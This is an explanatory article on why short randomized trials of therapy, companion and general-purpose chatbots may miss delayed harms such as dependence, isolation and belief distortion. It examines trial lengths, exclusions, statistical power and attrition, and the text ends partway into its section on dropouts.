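# Why short randomized trials of conversational AI may miss dependence and delayed harms

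## What chatbot trials test and what a delayed harm is

Many people now use chatbots for company, advice about their feelings or something close to therapy, and researchers have run randomized trials to test whether these conversations relieve depression and anxiety. Most of those trials last a few weeks, but a person may use a chatbot for years. Some of the harms that worry clinicians, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, loss of contact with other people or a drift into false beliefs, might take months to appear. A trial can therefore measure symptoms accurately at week four and still miss harms that appear by month ten.

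### Kinds of chatbot and how many people use them

Therapy chatbots are built to treat or relieve mental health symptoms. A team at Dartmouth College trained one, Therabot, on therapist–patient dialogues that the team wrote to simulate cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that aims to change habits of thought and behaviour. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer users a friend or partner. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are assistants for any task, and some people also confide in them.

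Chatbots also differ in how they produce replies. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines rule-based chatbots as those that follow decision trees, keyword matching or fixed options, so every reply is prewritten. Generative chatbots compose new text with a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of writing to continue a conversation. They talk more naturally, but nobody can check all their replies in advance. A therapy chatbot can be either kind. Replika, ChatGPT and similar chatbots are now generative, so a clean safety record for a rule-based therapy program is weak evidence that they are safe.

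Most emotional use seems to take place on general-purpose chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial began. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used tools such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

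Figures for American adults are lower. In February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 10% of US adults ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. In the same survey, use for emotional support or advice ranged from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). A poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited in WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings*, found that 16% of US adults had turned to AI for their mental health in the past year.

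The estimates differ partly because some are shares of all adults and others are shares of AI users. About half of US adults use chatbots, so Pew's 10% of adults is roughly a fifth of chatbot users. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a weighted survey average of 27% of AI users, which is not far from that. Reports before this review ranged from 3% to 70%. Estimates also vary with survey quality. Polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, while those that did not, or did not specify, averaged 36%.

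Estimates for young people vary even more. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found in November 2025 that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The team's previous survey, with slightly different wording, had found 13.1%. Of those who had asked, 5.8% did so daily or almost daily, and 63% had told nobody. But *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.7% of pupils surveyed in England in spring 2025 reported such use in the past year. Its questionnaire asked about sources of mental health support and listed AI among them, whereas many other surveys ask about AI and list its uses, so a pupil who once typed a worry into ChatGPT might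 well report it in one survey but not the other.

### How a randomized trial works

The surveys also show why comparing users with non-users is not enough to measure harm. In the English sample, pupils were more likely to use AI for support if they were often lonely, had ever self-harmed or had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI use it for help with their mental health, rising to almost half of those in severe distress. If users are lonelier than non-users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have led them to use it. Researchers call this confounding, where something that affects both use and outcome produces a link between them.

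Random assignment removes the problem. Researchers choose at random which participants get the chatbot, so the groups start out alike on average in loneliness and every other trait, measured or not. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment caused the difference.

Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) describes a trial of Therabot in which a Dartmouth team enrolled 210 adults who reported clinically significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. The team randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot. They received daily prompts to use it for the first four weeks, then had access without prompts for four more. The other 104 formed a waitlist control, a comparison group that gets the chatbot only after the comparison period, which here lasted eight weeks. Other trials use an active control,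 which gives the comparison group something else to do, such as reading a self-help book.

The team measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which people rate how often each of nine problems, such as "little interest or pleasure in doing things", has bothered them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. The GAD-7, usually used alongside it, measures anxiety over the same period with seven items, such as "feeling nervous, anxious or on edge", and totals run from 0 to 21. Neither questionnaire has an item about time spent with a chatbot, contact with friends or what the person has come to believe.

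After four weeks, the average PHQ-9 score had dropped by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and by 2.63 in the waitlist group. People tend to join such trials when they feel bad, and many improve even without treatment, so the effect is the difference between the two drops, 3.5 points. To compare trials that use different questionnaires, researchers divide this difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the SD were 5 points, the effect size would be 0.7. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

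The margin of error around an effect size matters as much as the effect size itself. Du and colleagues pooled trials of generative chatbots and found an effect on depression of 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −0.73 to 1.55. The result was not statistically significant, and it is compatible with both a large benefit and considerable harm. A finding of "no significant difference" in a table of harms can also leave open both possibilities.

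Two further conventions help keep investigators' hopes from biasing a trial's result. First, investigators name a primary outcome in advance, the single measurement, at a single time point, that the trial will be judged on. This stops them from picking the most flattering of twenty results afterwards. Second, they compare people according to the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they then did, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. Someone who abandons the chatbot after two days still counts in the chatbot group, because the people who quit may be the ones it did not suit.

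Most medical journals expect trial reports to follow CONSORT, a checklist of 30 items. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version. Reports should give the time point for every outcome, say how harms were defined and whether they were looked for systematically, date the follow-up period (measurement after the assigned period of use has ended) for harms as well as benefits, and list all harms in each group. The checklist governs only what is disclosed, so a four-week trial with no question about loneliness can satisfy every item. A reader who knows where to look will still be able to see both limitations in the report.

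### Dependence, isolation and belief distortion

Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for emotional support and feeling distressed when it is unavailable. Kirk and colleagues mention reports, which they call circumstantial, of users in distress after an outage or a change to the service cut them off from an AI companion. Frequent use alone is not dependence, and enjoyment is a poor measure of it. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and a person can keep seeking out something they enjoy less and less. A satisfaction rating at the end of a trial measures liking, not wanting to return. Problematic use, a related term, means use that continues despite harm to sleep, work, relationships or health.

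Isolation can mean having less contact with other people, which shows in behaviour, or feeling a lack of contact, which is loneliness. The two don't always change together. Someone who spends evenings talking to a chatbot may see fewer friends but feel less lonely. A person who stops seeing a counsellor after starting to talk to a chatbot has also lost human contact. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* surveyed US adults aged 18 to 49 and found that roughly one in four AI users reported seeking human counselling less. The sample came from a commercial panel and does not represent the country, and some of these users may have sought less counselling because they needed less.

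Belief distortion is a shift towards false or ungrounded beliefs that chatbot use helps to produce or sustain. In a mild case, a chatbot tells a user every evening that a colleague is treating them unfairly, and the user becomes surer of it than the facts allow. The most severe form is delusion. The family of a Florida man has sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot contributed to his paranoia and suicide (Insurance Journal, 2026). Bodner and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 11% of those who used AI for mental health support said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis. That figure relies on people's own account of the cause, and there was no comparison group to show how many would have worsened anyway.

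### Four reasons a trial can miss a harm

Suppose that a chatbot really does cause one of these harms, and that a trial of it finds nothing.

The harm may start after the trial ends. For example, a participant might use the chatbot lightly during an eight-week trial, then start relying on it every night when a relationship ends five months later. Even with ten times as many participants, the trial would have missed this harm because it had not begun by the last measurement.

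A delayed harm may also begin on the first day and accumulate slowly. If chatbot use raised loneliness by a steady 0.01 SD a week, the groups would differ by 0.08 SD after eight weeks and by 0.52 SD, a medium-sized effect, after a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 2,450 people per group at eight weeks, but only about 58 at one year. A trial of Therabot's size, with about 105 people per group, would reach that 80% chance after roughly nine months. This example is invented, and real harms are unlikely to grow linearly, but it shows how a short trial can miss a harm that a longer trial of the same size would probably detect.

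A small trial can easily miss a rare harm. If a chatbot triggered a delusional episode in one user in a thousand, a trial that gave it to 106 people would have about a 90% chance of including no cases. Among the 8.2 million young Americans in McBain and colleagues' estimate, the same rate would mean about 8,200 cases. Harm to a few participants also has little effect on a group average. If loneliness rose by one SD in five of the 106 people and did not change in the rest, the group's mean would rise by less than 0.05 SD.

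Finally, a harm may appear only when access ends. Dependence in particular can go unnoticed while the chatbot is available. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The Therabot group had access to its chatbot through the last comparison at week eight, so the comparison did not cover any period without it. The waitlist group then received Therabot too, which left no untreated group for later comparisons.

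A delayed harm is one that appears, or becomes large enough to detect, only after a trial's last measurement. This includes harms that start late, harms that build slowly, and distress at losing the chatbot if measurement ends while people still have it. Rare harms are a separate problem because they can occur on the first day. All four reasons for missing a harm assume that the trial measured the right outcome. If participants aren't asked about loneliness, the results won't show even a fast and common rise in it.

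Short trials still suit the question their designers usually ask, which is whether symptoms fall over a course of treatment. Longer trials have their own problems. Du and colleagues excluded interventions of more than 26 weeks from their review, arguing that fading engagement, changes in the AI and outside events interfere with the result. Outside events are the weakest of these reasons in a randomized trial, because they affect both groups alike. Fading engagement and changes in the AI are real problems, since after a year half the participants may have stopped using the chatbot and the company may have replaced the model behind it. Slow harms may also be small or nonexistent, in which case short trials have missed nothing.

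A trial that reports no harm can rule out only some kinds of harm. In the Therabot trial, the depression scores make it very unlikely that eight weeks of access worsened depression on average in adults like those enrolled. The scores don't show whether a few participants got worse, what a year of use would do, or how people would have fared if they had lost access to the chatbot.

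## How long the trials run

Whether a trial could have caught a slow harm depends on how long the harm takes to develop and how long participants had used the chatbot when the researchers last compared the groups. Trial reports give the length of use, but how long it takes to become dependent on a chatbot, or to drift into false beliefs with its help, is largely guesswork. A simple model shows how much that time affects a trial's chance of detecting the harm.

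### How long a harm needs

Suppose that no user comes to harm during the first L months of use, and that from then on users come to harm at a steady monthly rate h. The share who have come to harm after t months of use is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−h(t − L)) for t > L,

and zero until then. The term exp(−h(t − L)) is the share still unharmed. It shrinks a little less each month, because fewer people remain who could come to harm for the first time.

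If a harm such as coming to rely on the chatbot every night occurs at a rate of 1% a month after a three-month delay, four-week and eight-week trials would end before any cases appeared. The harm would affect 3.0% of users after six months, 8.6% after a year and 18.9% after two years. In a group of 106, the size of the Therabot group, that would be about nine people at one year.

Even if the rate of harm were 5% a month, enough to harm 36% of users within a year, a four-week trial would still find no cases because of the delay before harm appears. Without that delay, adding participants would help. At a rate of 1% a month, a trial of 106 people would produce about one case by week four, and a trial ten times as large would produce about ten.

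The model is crude. Delays differ from person to person, so a few users would be harmed early. A real trial would also have to subtract the people who develop the same problems without a chatbot. The variable t counts months of use, so someone who uses a chatbot for four weeks and fills in a questionnaire a year later has had one month of exposure.

### The lengths of 39 trials

*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots in the management of depressive and anxiety symptoms* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 randomized trials, found in searches through October 2025, and lists their durations. The table below groups the trials by listed duration and shows the share of users in the example above who would have been harmed by the end of a trial that long.

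| Listed duration | Trials | Of which generative | Harmed by the end (1% a month after 3 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 weeks | 11 | 3 | 0% |
| About 4 weeks | 8 | 3 | 0% |
| 24 to 60 days | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 to 8 weeks | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 weeks | 2 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 5 months | 3 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 6 months | 1 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 12 months | 1 | 0 | 8.6% |

The typical trial lasted about a month, and two consisted of a single session. Thirty-two of the 39 trials would have ended before the example harm began.

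Only two trials lasted six months or longer, and neither tested a generative chatbot. One tested Tessa, a chatbot meant to reduce the risk of eating disorders, with 700 women in the United States for six months. The other tested Laura, a chatbot that helps people manage type 2 diabetes, with Australian adults for a year.

Six of the eight generative trials lasted four weeks or less. The longest ran for five months with 124 parents in Hong Kong. The next longest, a 16-week trial of a chatbot called XiaoNan, may not have tested a generative chatbot. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms*, classify XiaoNan as a chatbot that retrieves prepared replies.

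A trial described as "long" in a review may have lasted only a month. Sohn and colleagues, for example, compared long trials with short ones and put the boundary at four weeks. The estimated benefit in long trials was two to three times that in short trials, although the difference was not statistically significant. This result has no bearing on the effects of a year of use.

A listed duration can also understate how long researchers followed participants. Sohn and colleagues list the Therabot trial as four weeks long, which was the period of daily prompts, but the trial's researchers measured participants again at eight weeks. The safest figure in a trial report is the time from the start of the trial to the last measurement taken while the control group still had no chatbot.

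Trials in other reviews ran for similar lengths of time. Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2026), in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, examined 14 earlier reviews and listed a lack of longitudinal studies among the main gaps. One of those reviews included 32 studies, only one of which ran for more than 16 weeks. Yuan and colleagues found ten eligible trials of AI-based chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, with programmes lasting one to 16 weeks. They searched again in August 2026 and found no more eligible trials.

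### What follow-up adds

Some trials measure participants again after the programme has ended. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 trials in adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. At the end of the programme, the chatbot groups were ahead of the control groups by 0.55 SD on depression and 0.26 SD on anxiety. At follow-up, the lead was 0.32 SD on depression and 0.19 SD on anxiety, and the difference on anxiety was no longer statistically significant (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.43).

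Eighteen of the 29 trials reported no follow-up. Five followed people for one month, two for eight weeks and three for three months, and one measured outcomes at both three and six months. The review calls the pooled follow-up results "long-term efficacy", but most of the trials behind them followed people for one to three months.

The loss of benefit is less certain than the drop from 0.55 to 0.32 suggests. The depression estimate drew on 27 trials at the end of the programme but only nine at follow-up, so part of the drop may reflect which research teams chose to follow people up. The confidence intervals also overlap (0.40 to 0.70 at the end of the programme and 0.09 to 0.55 at follow-up). The anxiety estimate barely changed, and it lost statistical significance largely because the number of trials fell from 25 to eight, which widened the margin of error. The effects also did not shrink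 steadily over time. For anxiety, trials with follow-ups of three months or more had a larger estimated benefit (0.32) than those with shorter follow-ups (0.06), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

A benefit may fade just because the control group catches up, which is not a harm. Harm would mean that the chatbot group ended up worse off than the controls. The pooled results show no sign of that on average, but they don't rule it out in every setting. Gong and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar trial should fall. For depression at follow-up, it runs from a benefit of 0.93 SD to a worsening of 0.29 SD.

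Follow-up after a programme is good for finding distress at losing the chatbot, if access really has ended and someone asks about the distress. It is much less useful for finding harms that take months of use to develop. A four-week programme with a measurement six months later still includes at most four weeks of chatbot use, and often less. In the trials that Gong and colleagues could summarise, people used the chatbot on about 13 days in a four-week period. If dependence takes three months of regular use to develop, these participants had little chance of developing it, however long the researchers waited.

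### The Therabot trial, step by step

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) describes the first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot, in people with clinical-level symptoms. The trial's defenders and critics both cite it. The researchers recruited 210 participants across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Many participants had more than one of the conditions under study, such as both depression and anxiety.

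The Therabot group received daily prompts for four weeks, then kept access to the app without prompts for four more. The team measured symptoms at the start, week four and week eight. If a participant mentioned suicidal thoughts, the app showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Trained staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted the participant when a reply was inappropriate.

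The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, gives the results at both time points. The gap in depression scores between the Therabot group and the waitlist was 3.5 points at week four and 3.7 at week eight, when scores had dropped by 7.93 and 4.22 points respectively. Between week four and week eight, the effect size fell from 0.84 to 0.79 for anxiety and from 0.82 to 0.63 for concerns about weight. Only seven people dropped out. But participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so hope in the Therabot group and disappointment on the waitlist could account for some of the difference.

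Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), led with larger numbers, including an average 51% drop in depression symptoms. That figure compares Therabot users' scores with their own earlier scores. The waitlist group, which had no chatbot, improved more than half as much, so Therabot can account for only part of the 51%.

Participants used Therabot lightly compared with devoted chatbot users. They sent an average of 260 messages on 24 different days and spent about six hours with it in total, or roughly 15 minutes per day of use. In their summary, Heinz and colleagues say these figures cover the first four weeks, but at least one participant used the app on 60 days, so the figures must cover a much longer period. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for half an hour every evening reaches six hours in 12 days. The trial's reassuring results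 therefore apply to light use over a short period.

Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, such as medical advice it should not have given. So a short trial can pick up immediate dangers if researchers read the conversations. But this trial tested Therabot together with a team of clinicians monitoring the conversations, which somebody confiding in a general-purpose chatbot at home doesn't have. The results can't show what would have happened to the participants without that team.

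Some users also showed signs of attachment. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, told Dartmouth's news office that the team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend", and use sometimes rose in the middle of the night. Michael Heinz, the lead author, told Valley News (2026) that some users had bonded with Therabot and were, he thought, disappointed when the trial ended. His team now ends each study with a formal hand-off. Disappointment is very different from dependence, and people also feel it when human therapy ends. But the trial could not measure how strong it was, because nobody had lost access to Therabot by the time the groups were last compared.

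Giving the waitlist group Therabot after week eight was fair to people who had enrolled because they felt unwell, and the promise of later access probably helps recruitment. But it also ended the comparison between Therabot and no Therabot. After that, the groups differed only in that one had started eight weeks earlier. In the example with a three-month delay, 8.6% of the original Therabot group and 6.9% of the waitlist group would have come to harm a year after the trial began. A researcher could see the gap of 1.7 percentage points and mistake a substantial harm for a trivial one. Even ten years of follow-up would not restore the comparison, and the gap would eventually close if everyone susceptible came to harm within several months of starting.

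### Longer trials of generative chatbots

Several trials of Therabot in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start in July 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*). A month later, Therabot was still available only in research studies, according to Valley News, and Heinz could not say when or whether it would reach the public.

Trials of other generative chatbots have mostly been just as brief. The makers of Woebot, a rule-based therapy chatbot, tested a version with generative elements against the standard version in 160 adults. That study, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, lasted two weeks and had no follow-up. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared a generative support tool with digital workbooks over six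 weeks. People did more of the exercises with the tool, but their symptoms improved no more than with the workbooks.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a somewhat longer trial, which followed students at several institutions over a semester. Some of them had Flourish, an app that uses generative AI to promote wellbeing. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among students with the app. The researchers suspect that this difference arose because Flourish encourages users to do things with and for other people, such as expressing gratitude. If they are right, the finding may not apply to a companion chatbot presented as a friend.

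One trial has lasted a full year and gives the best evidence so far against a large delayed effect on mood. In *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, Yesil (2026) describes a study of 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half received access to a generative chatbot for maternal health, and the other half received a children's book every month. At 12 months, the groups' anxiety scores differed by 0.10 points on the 21-point GAD-7 scale, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.96. On depression, the chatbot group was 0.23 points better on the 27-point PHQ-9, with an interval from 1.05 points better to 0.59 points worse. These results are hard to reconcile with an average worsening of more than about one point on either scale after a year of access.

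The control group received a modest gift of books unrelated to chatbots, rather than a promise of later access, so the comparison stayed intact for the whole year. A year-long randomized trial of a generative chatbot is therefore feasible.

The trial is still a limited test of these harms. A chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and infants gives people less reason to grow attached than one that plays a partner. The trial compared people who had access to the chatbot with people who didn't, so participants who hardly opened the app dilute any effect on heavy users. People in the book group could presumably also use ChatGPT. The outcomes Yesil lists include emergency visits, contraception and sleep, but not dependence, loneliness or beliefs. In an exploratory analysis within the chatbot group, heavier users did report more anxiety, but the analysis cannot show whether anxious parents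 asked more questions or the chatbot's answers added to their worry.

This trial is an exception. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative AI. The meta-analysis found little follow-up beyond three months and only a small benefit for depression (0.21 SD). Many chatbot trials also record harms poorly, so longer follow-up alone would not have fixed them.

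### The case for short trials

A month or two is a reasonable length for a trial that measures symptom relief. The PHQ-9 covers only the past two weeks, so it can register a change well within four weeks. In the Therabot trial, the gap in depression scores between the groups was almost the same at week eight as at week four. The second month added little evidence about whether Therabot helps, beyond showing that the benefit lasted that long.

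Short trials also keep most of their participants. The Therabot trial lost seven of 210. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and only 37% answered the second time. That was a survey, not a trial, but anyone planning a year-long study of chatbot users has to allow for such losses. A long trial that loses most of its participants may be less informative than a short one with few dropouts.

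Chatbots can change faster than a long trial can finish. The maternal health trial enrolled its first participants in October 2023 and finished follow-up in December 2025, and its results appeared in 2026. By then general-purpose chatbots had gone through several generations. A company that waited three years for safety data would learn about a product it no longer sold. It makes sense to run a short trial first, drop the chatbots that do no good or cause immediate trouble, and save the expensive year-long studies for the rest. Some slow harms may also have early signs, which is why a few four-week trials were designed to measure attachment.

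Longer programmes also seem to help more. In Gong and colleagues' review, the estimated benefit for depression was 0.49 SD in programmes of one to four weeks, 0.61 in those of five to eight weeks and 0.78 in those of nine to 16 weeks. If chatbots did people more harm the longer they used them, one might expect the benefit to shrink in longer programmes.

This pattern is only weak evidence. The differences were not statistically significant, and the longest category contains only three trials. Anxiety did not show the same pattern, with estimates of 0.23, 0.38 and 0.17. The trials also tested different chatbots on different people, so programme length may not be the cause. A rising benefit for depression is also compatible with growing dependence, since a person can feel better partly because the chatbot is always there. The longest of these programmes ended at 16 weeks, about three weeks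 after the first cases would appear in the example with a three-month delay.

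## Who is enrolled, who drops out and how rare a harm can be seen

Even a year-long trial can miss a harm if the people prone to it never took part or left before the last measurement. A trial can also be too small to detect a rare harm. Readers can check for these problems in most trial reports, which list who could join, how many people were in each group and how many answered the final questionnaire.

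### People whom trials turn away

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* tested a generative version of Woebot for two weeks with participants aged 18 or over. The trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. It also excluded anyone who had used Woebot before, which kept out people who already relied on it.

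Trials of digital treatments for depression and anxiety often exclude people because of suicide risk. Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*, cite two reviews, from 2016 and 2022, in which 60% to 90% of trials did so. These reviews were not limited to chatbots. In the 2016 review, 70% of trials excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts, but only about 15% excluded people for a past history, such as an earlier attempt.

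Many trials also exclude people with psychotic or bipolar disorders. *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation* describes a trial of an app for people aged 17 to 24 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Even this trial excluded anyone diagnosed with a psychotic or bipolar disorder in the previous 30 days. The researchers thought these people were probably not yet on a stable treatment, so taking part might put them at risk.

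Children and teenagers are mostly missing too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, reviewed 26 studies, only one of which focused on adolescents. It tested a chatbot that helped Chinese pupils aged 11 to 14 read in English, and measured their anxiety about reading. Yet in McBain and colleagues' survey of November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when they were upset.

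Reviews can exclude the same people again. Du and colleagues left out studies of people at risk of suicide, people with psychotic or bipolar disorders and children under 14, so their estimates would not include any chatbot trials in these groups.

These exclusions protect people in crisis, who need treatment straight away and could be endangered by an untested chatbot or an eight-week waitlist. Staff who run a trial remotely may also be unable to reach someone who gets worse. In a smartphone trial that Jaroszewski and colleagues describe, 11 participants triggered safety alerts, one of whom staff never reached despite several calls and emails.

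But the exclusions also remove the people clinicians worry about most. Past suicidal thoughts and attempts are the strongest known predictors of later ones, and someone who has had delusions before may be more likely to develop new ones with a chatbot's encouragement. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and have a 5% chance of serious harm within a year, while everyone else has a 1 in 10,000 chance. About 11 in 10,000 users overall would be seriously harmed. A trial that excluded the vulnerable 2% could correctly estimate its participants' risk at 1 in 10,000 and still understate the public's risk by a factor of about 11.

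These people plausibly face more risk from chatbots, but nobody knows how much more, partly because trials leave them out. Much of the evidence comes from simulated conversations. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 29 articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 of which tested replies to invented cases or standard questions. The chatbots typically gave adequate safety information when asked about suicide, but they sometimes judged severe cases to be milder or worse than professionals did. Such tests can identify bad replies but not how talking to a chatbot every night for six months affects a person with schizophrenia.

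People in severe distress already use chatbots, whether or not trials enroll them. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites OpenAI data showing that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress. It also notes that there are hardly any estimates of how many psychiatric patients use chatbots for their mental health.

Researchers can include people at higher risk if they watch them closely. The trial that Jaroszewski and colleagues describe tested an app for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. It accepted people who had attempted suicide, but not those with active suicidal thoughts in the past month. Participants answered a short survey every week, and a clinician phoned within 24 hours if an answer was worrying. Eight of the 80 participants had attempted suicide before the trial, and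 nobody reported an attempt during it. *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* went further by enrolling people who were in hospital because of a suicide attempt or suicidal thoughts, and required them to name at least two emergency contacts. Neither trial tested a chatbot, but a chatbot trial could use the same safeguards.

Volunteers may also differ from other users in ways that no exclusion rule covers. In the Woebot trial, about 20% of participants were concerned about the use of AI, compared with 52% in a national poll. The trial cannot show whether people who are at ease with AI grow attached to a chatbot more readily or are less likely to give it too much importance.

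### How rare a harm a trial can detect

Suppose that 106 people use a chatbot, as in the Therabot group, and that none of them suffers a particular harm. (This is only an illustration. Heinz and colleagues did record safety concerns in the real trial.) The true risk could still be well above zero. If each user has a risk p of the harm, the chance that all n users escape it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, statisticians set that chance to 5%:

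(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a trial of 106 users finds no cases of a harm, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk at about 3/106, or 2.8%, so the harm could still affect as many as one user in 36. If the true risk were 1%, a trial of this size would find no cases about a third of the time.

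In the Woebot trial, none of the 81 people who used the generative version had a serious adverse event, such as one that is life-threatening or leads to a hospital stay. By the rule of three, the true risk could still be as high as 3.7%, and that limit applies only to two weeks of use by people who met the entry rules.

By the same rule, a trial needs about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000. The largest of the 29 trials that Gong and colleagues reviewed had 1,489 participants, including the control group.

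A single case would prove little anyway, because people also become suicidal or delusional without chatbots. Researchers need to show that the harm is more common in the chatbot group than in the control group. Suppose that 1% of people would develop a problem without the chatbot and 2% would with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial needs this many people in each group:

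n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two risks, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

The table below shows both calculations for groups of different sizes. The group in the second row is about as large as each group in the largest trial in Gong and colleagues' review.

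| People in each group | Highest risk compatible with no cases among users | Smallest rise from 1% with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 106 | 2.8% | to about 10% |
| 745 | 0.4% | to about 3% |
| 2,300 | 0.13% | to about 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | to about 1.4% |

Small trials can detect common harms. If a chatbot raised the share of people with a problem from 5% to 20%, a trial with about 73 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A trial as large as Therabot's would probably have found such an increase if it had measured the problem and lasted long enough for it to develop.

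Researchers can also pool small trials. The 29 trials in Gong and colleagues' review had a total of 5,686 participants, roughly enough to detect a rise in the rate of a harm from 1% to 2%. Pooling would work only if every trial had counted the same harm in the same way, and if the harm had time to appear.

### What an average can hide

Trials usually report the average change in symptoms, which can look good even when some people get worse. Suppose 90 of 100 users improve by 5 points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and the other 10 worsen by 5 points. The average improvement is 4 points, the same as if everyone had improved by 4. If the control group improved by 2.6 points, as the Therabot waitlist group did in its first four weeks, the chatbot would appear to help.

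A harmed minority widens the spread of scores, which could reveal the harm, but the effect is small. If the standard deviation of people's changes would otherwise be 5 points, the ten harmed users would raise it to only about 5.8. A trial with 100 people per group would detect that difference only about a third of the time.

It is better to count how many people in each group deteriorate, meaning that their symptoms worsen beyond a set threshold. The control group matters because many people have bad weeks whatever treatment they get. In the body dysmorphic disorder trial, a quarter of participants reported worse thoughts about death or suicide at some point than in the week before the trial. The researchers were comparing one week with the worst of many later weeks, so someone whose mood goes up and down was likely to have a worse week eventually. The figure also mixes weeks on the waitlist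 with weeks of using the app, so it is not evidence that the app caused harm.

Even a fair count of deteriorations gives only the chatbot's net effect. Suppose that ten people in 100 would deteriorate without a chatbot, and that the chatbot prevents five of these deteriorations but causes five in other people. Both groups would then have ten deteriorations per 100 people, and the trial would find no difference. To detect the harm, researchers would need to identify something that sets the harmed users apart, such as a history of delusions, and compare people with that history across the two groups. The trial would have to admit such people and be large enough to include plenty of them.

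### How many people drop out

Attrition is the loss of participants before the final measurement, which is different from participants giving up the chatbot. Someone who stops using the chatbot after two days but answers the last questionnaire is still in the results, while a daily user who ignores the questionnaire is missing from them.

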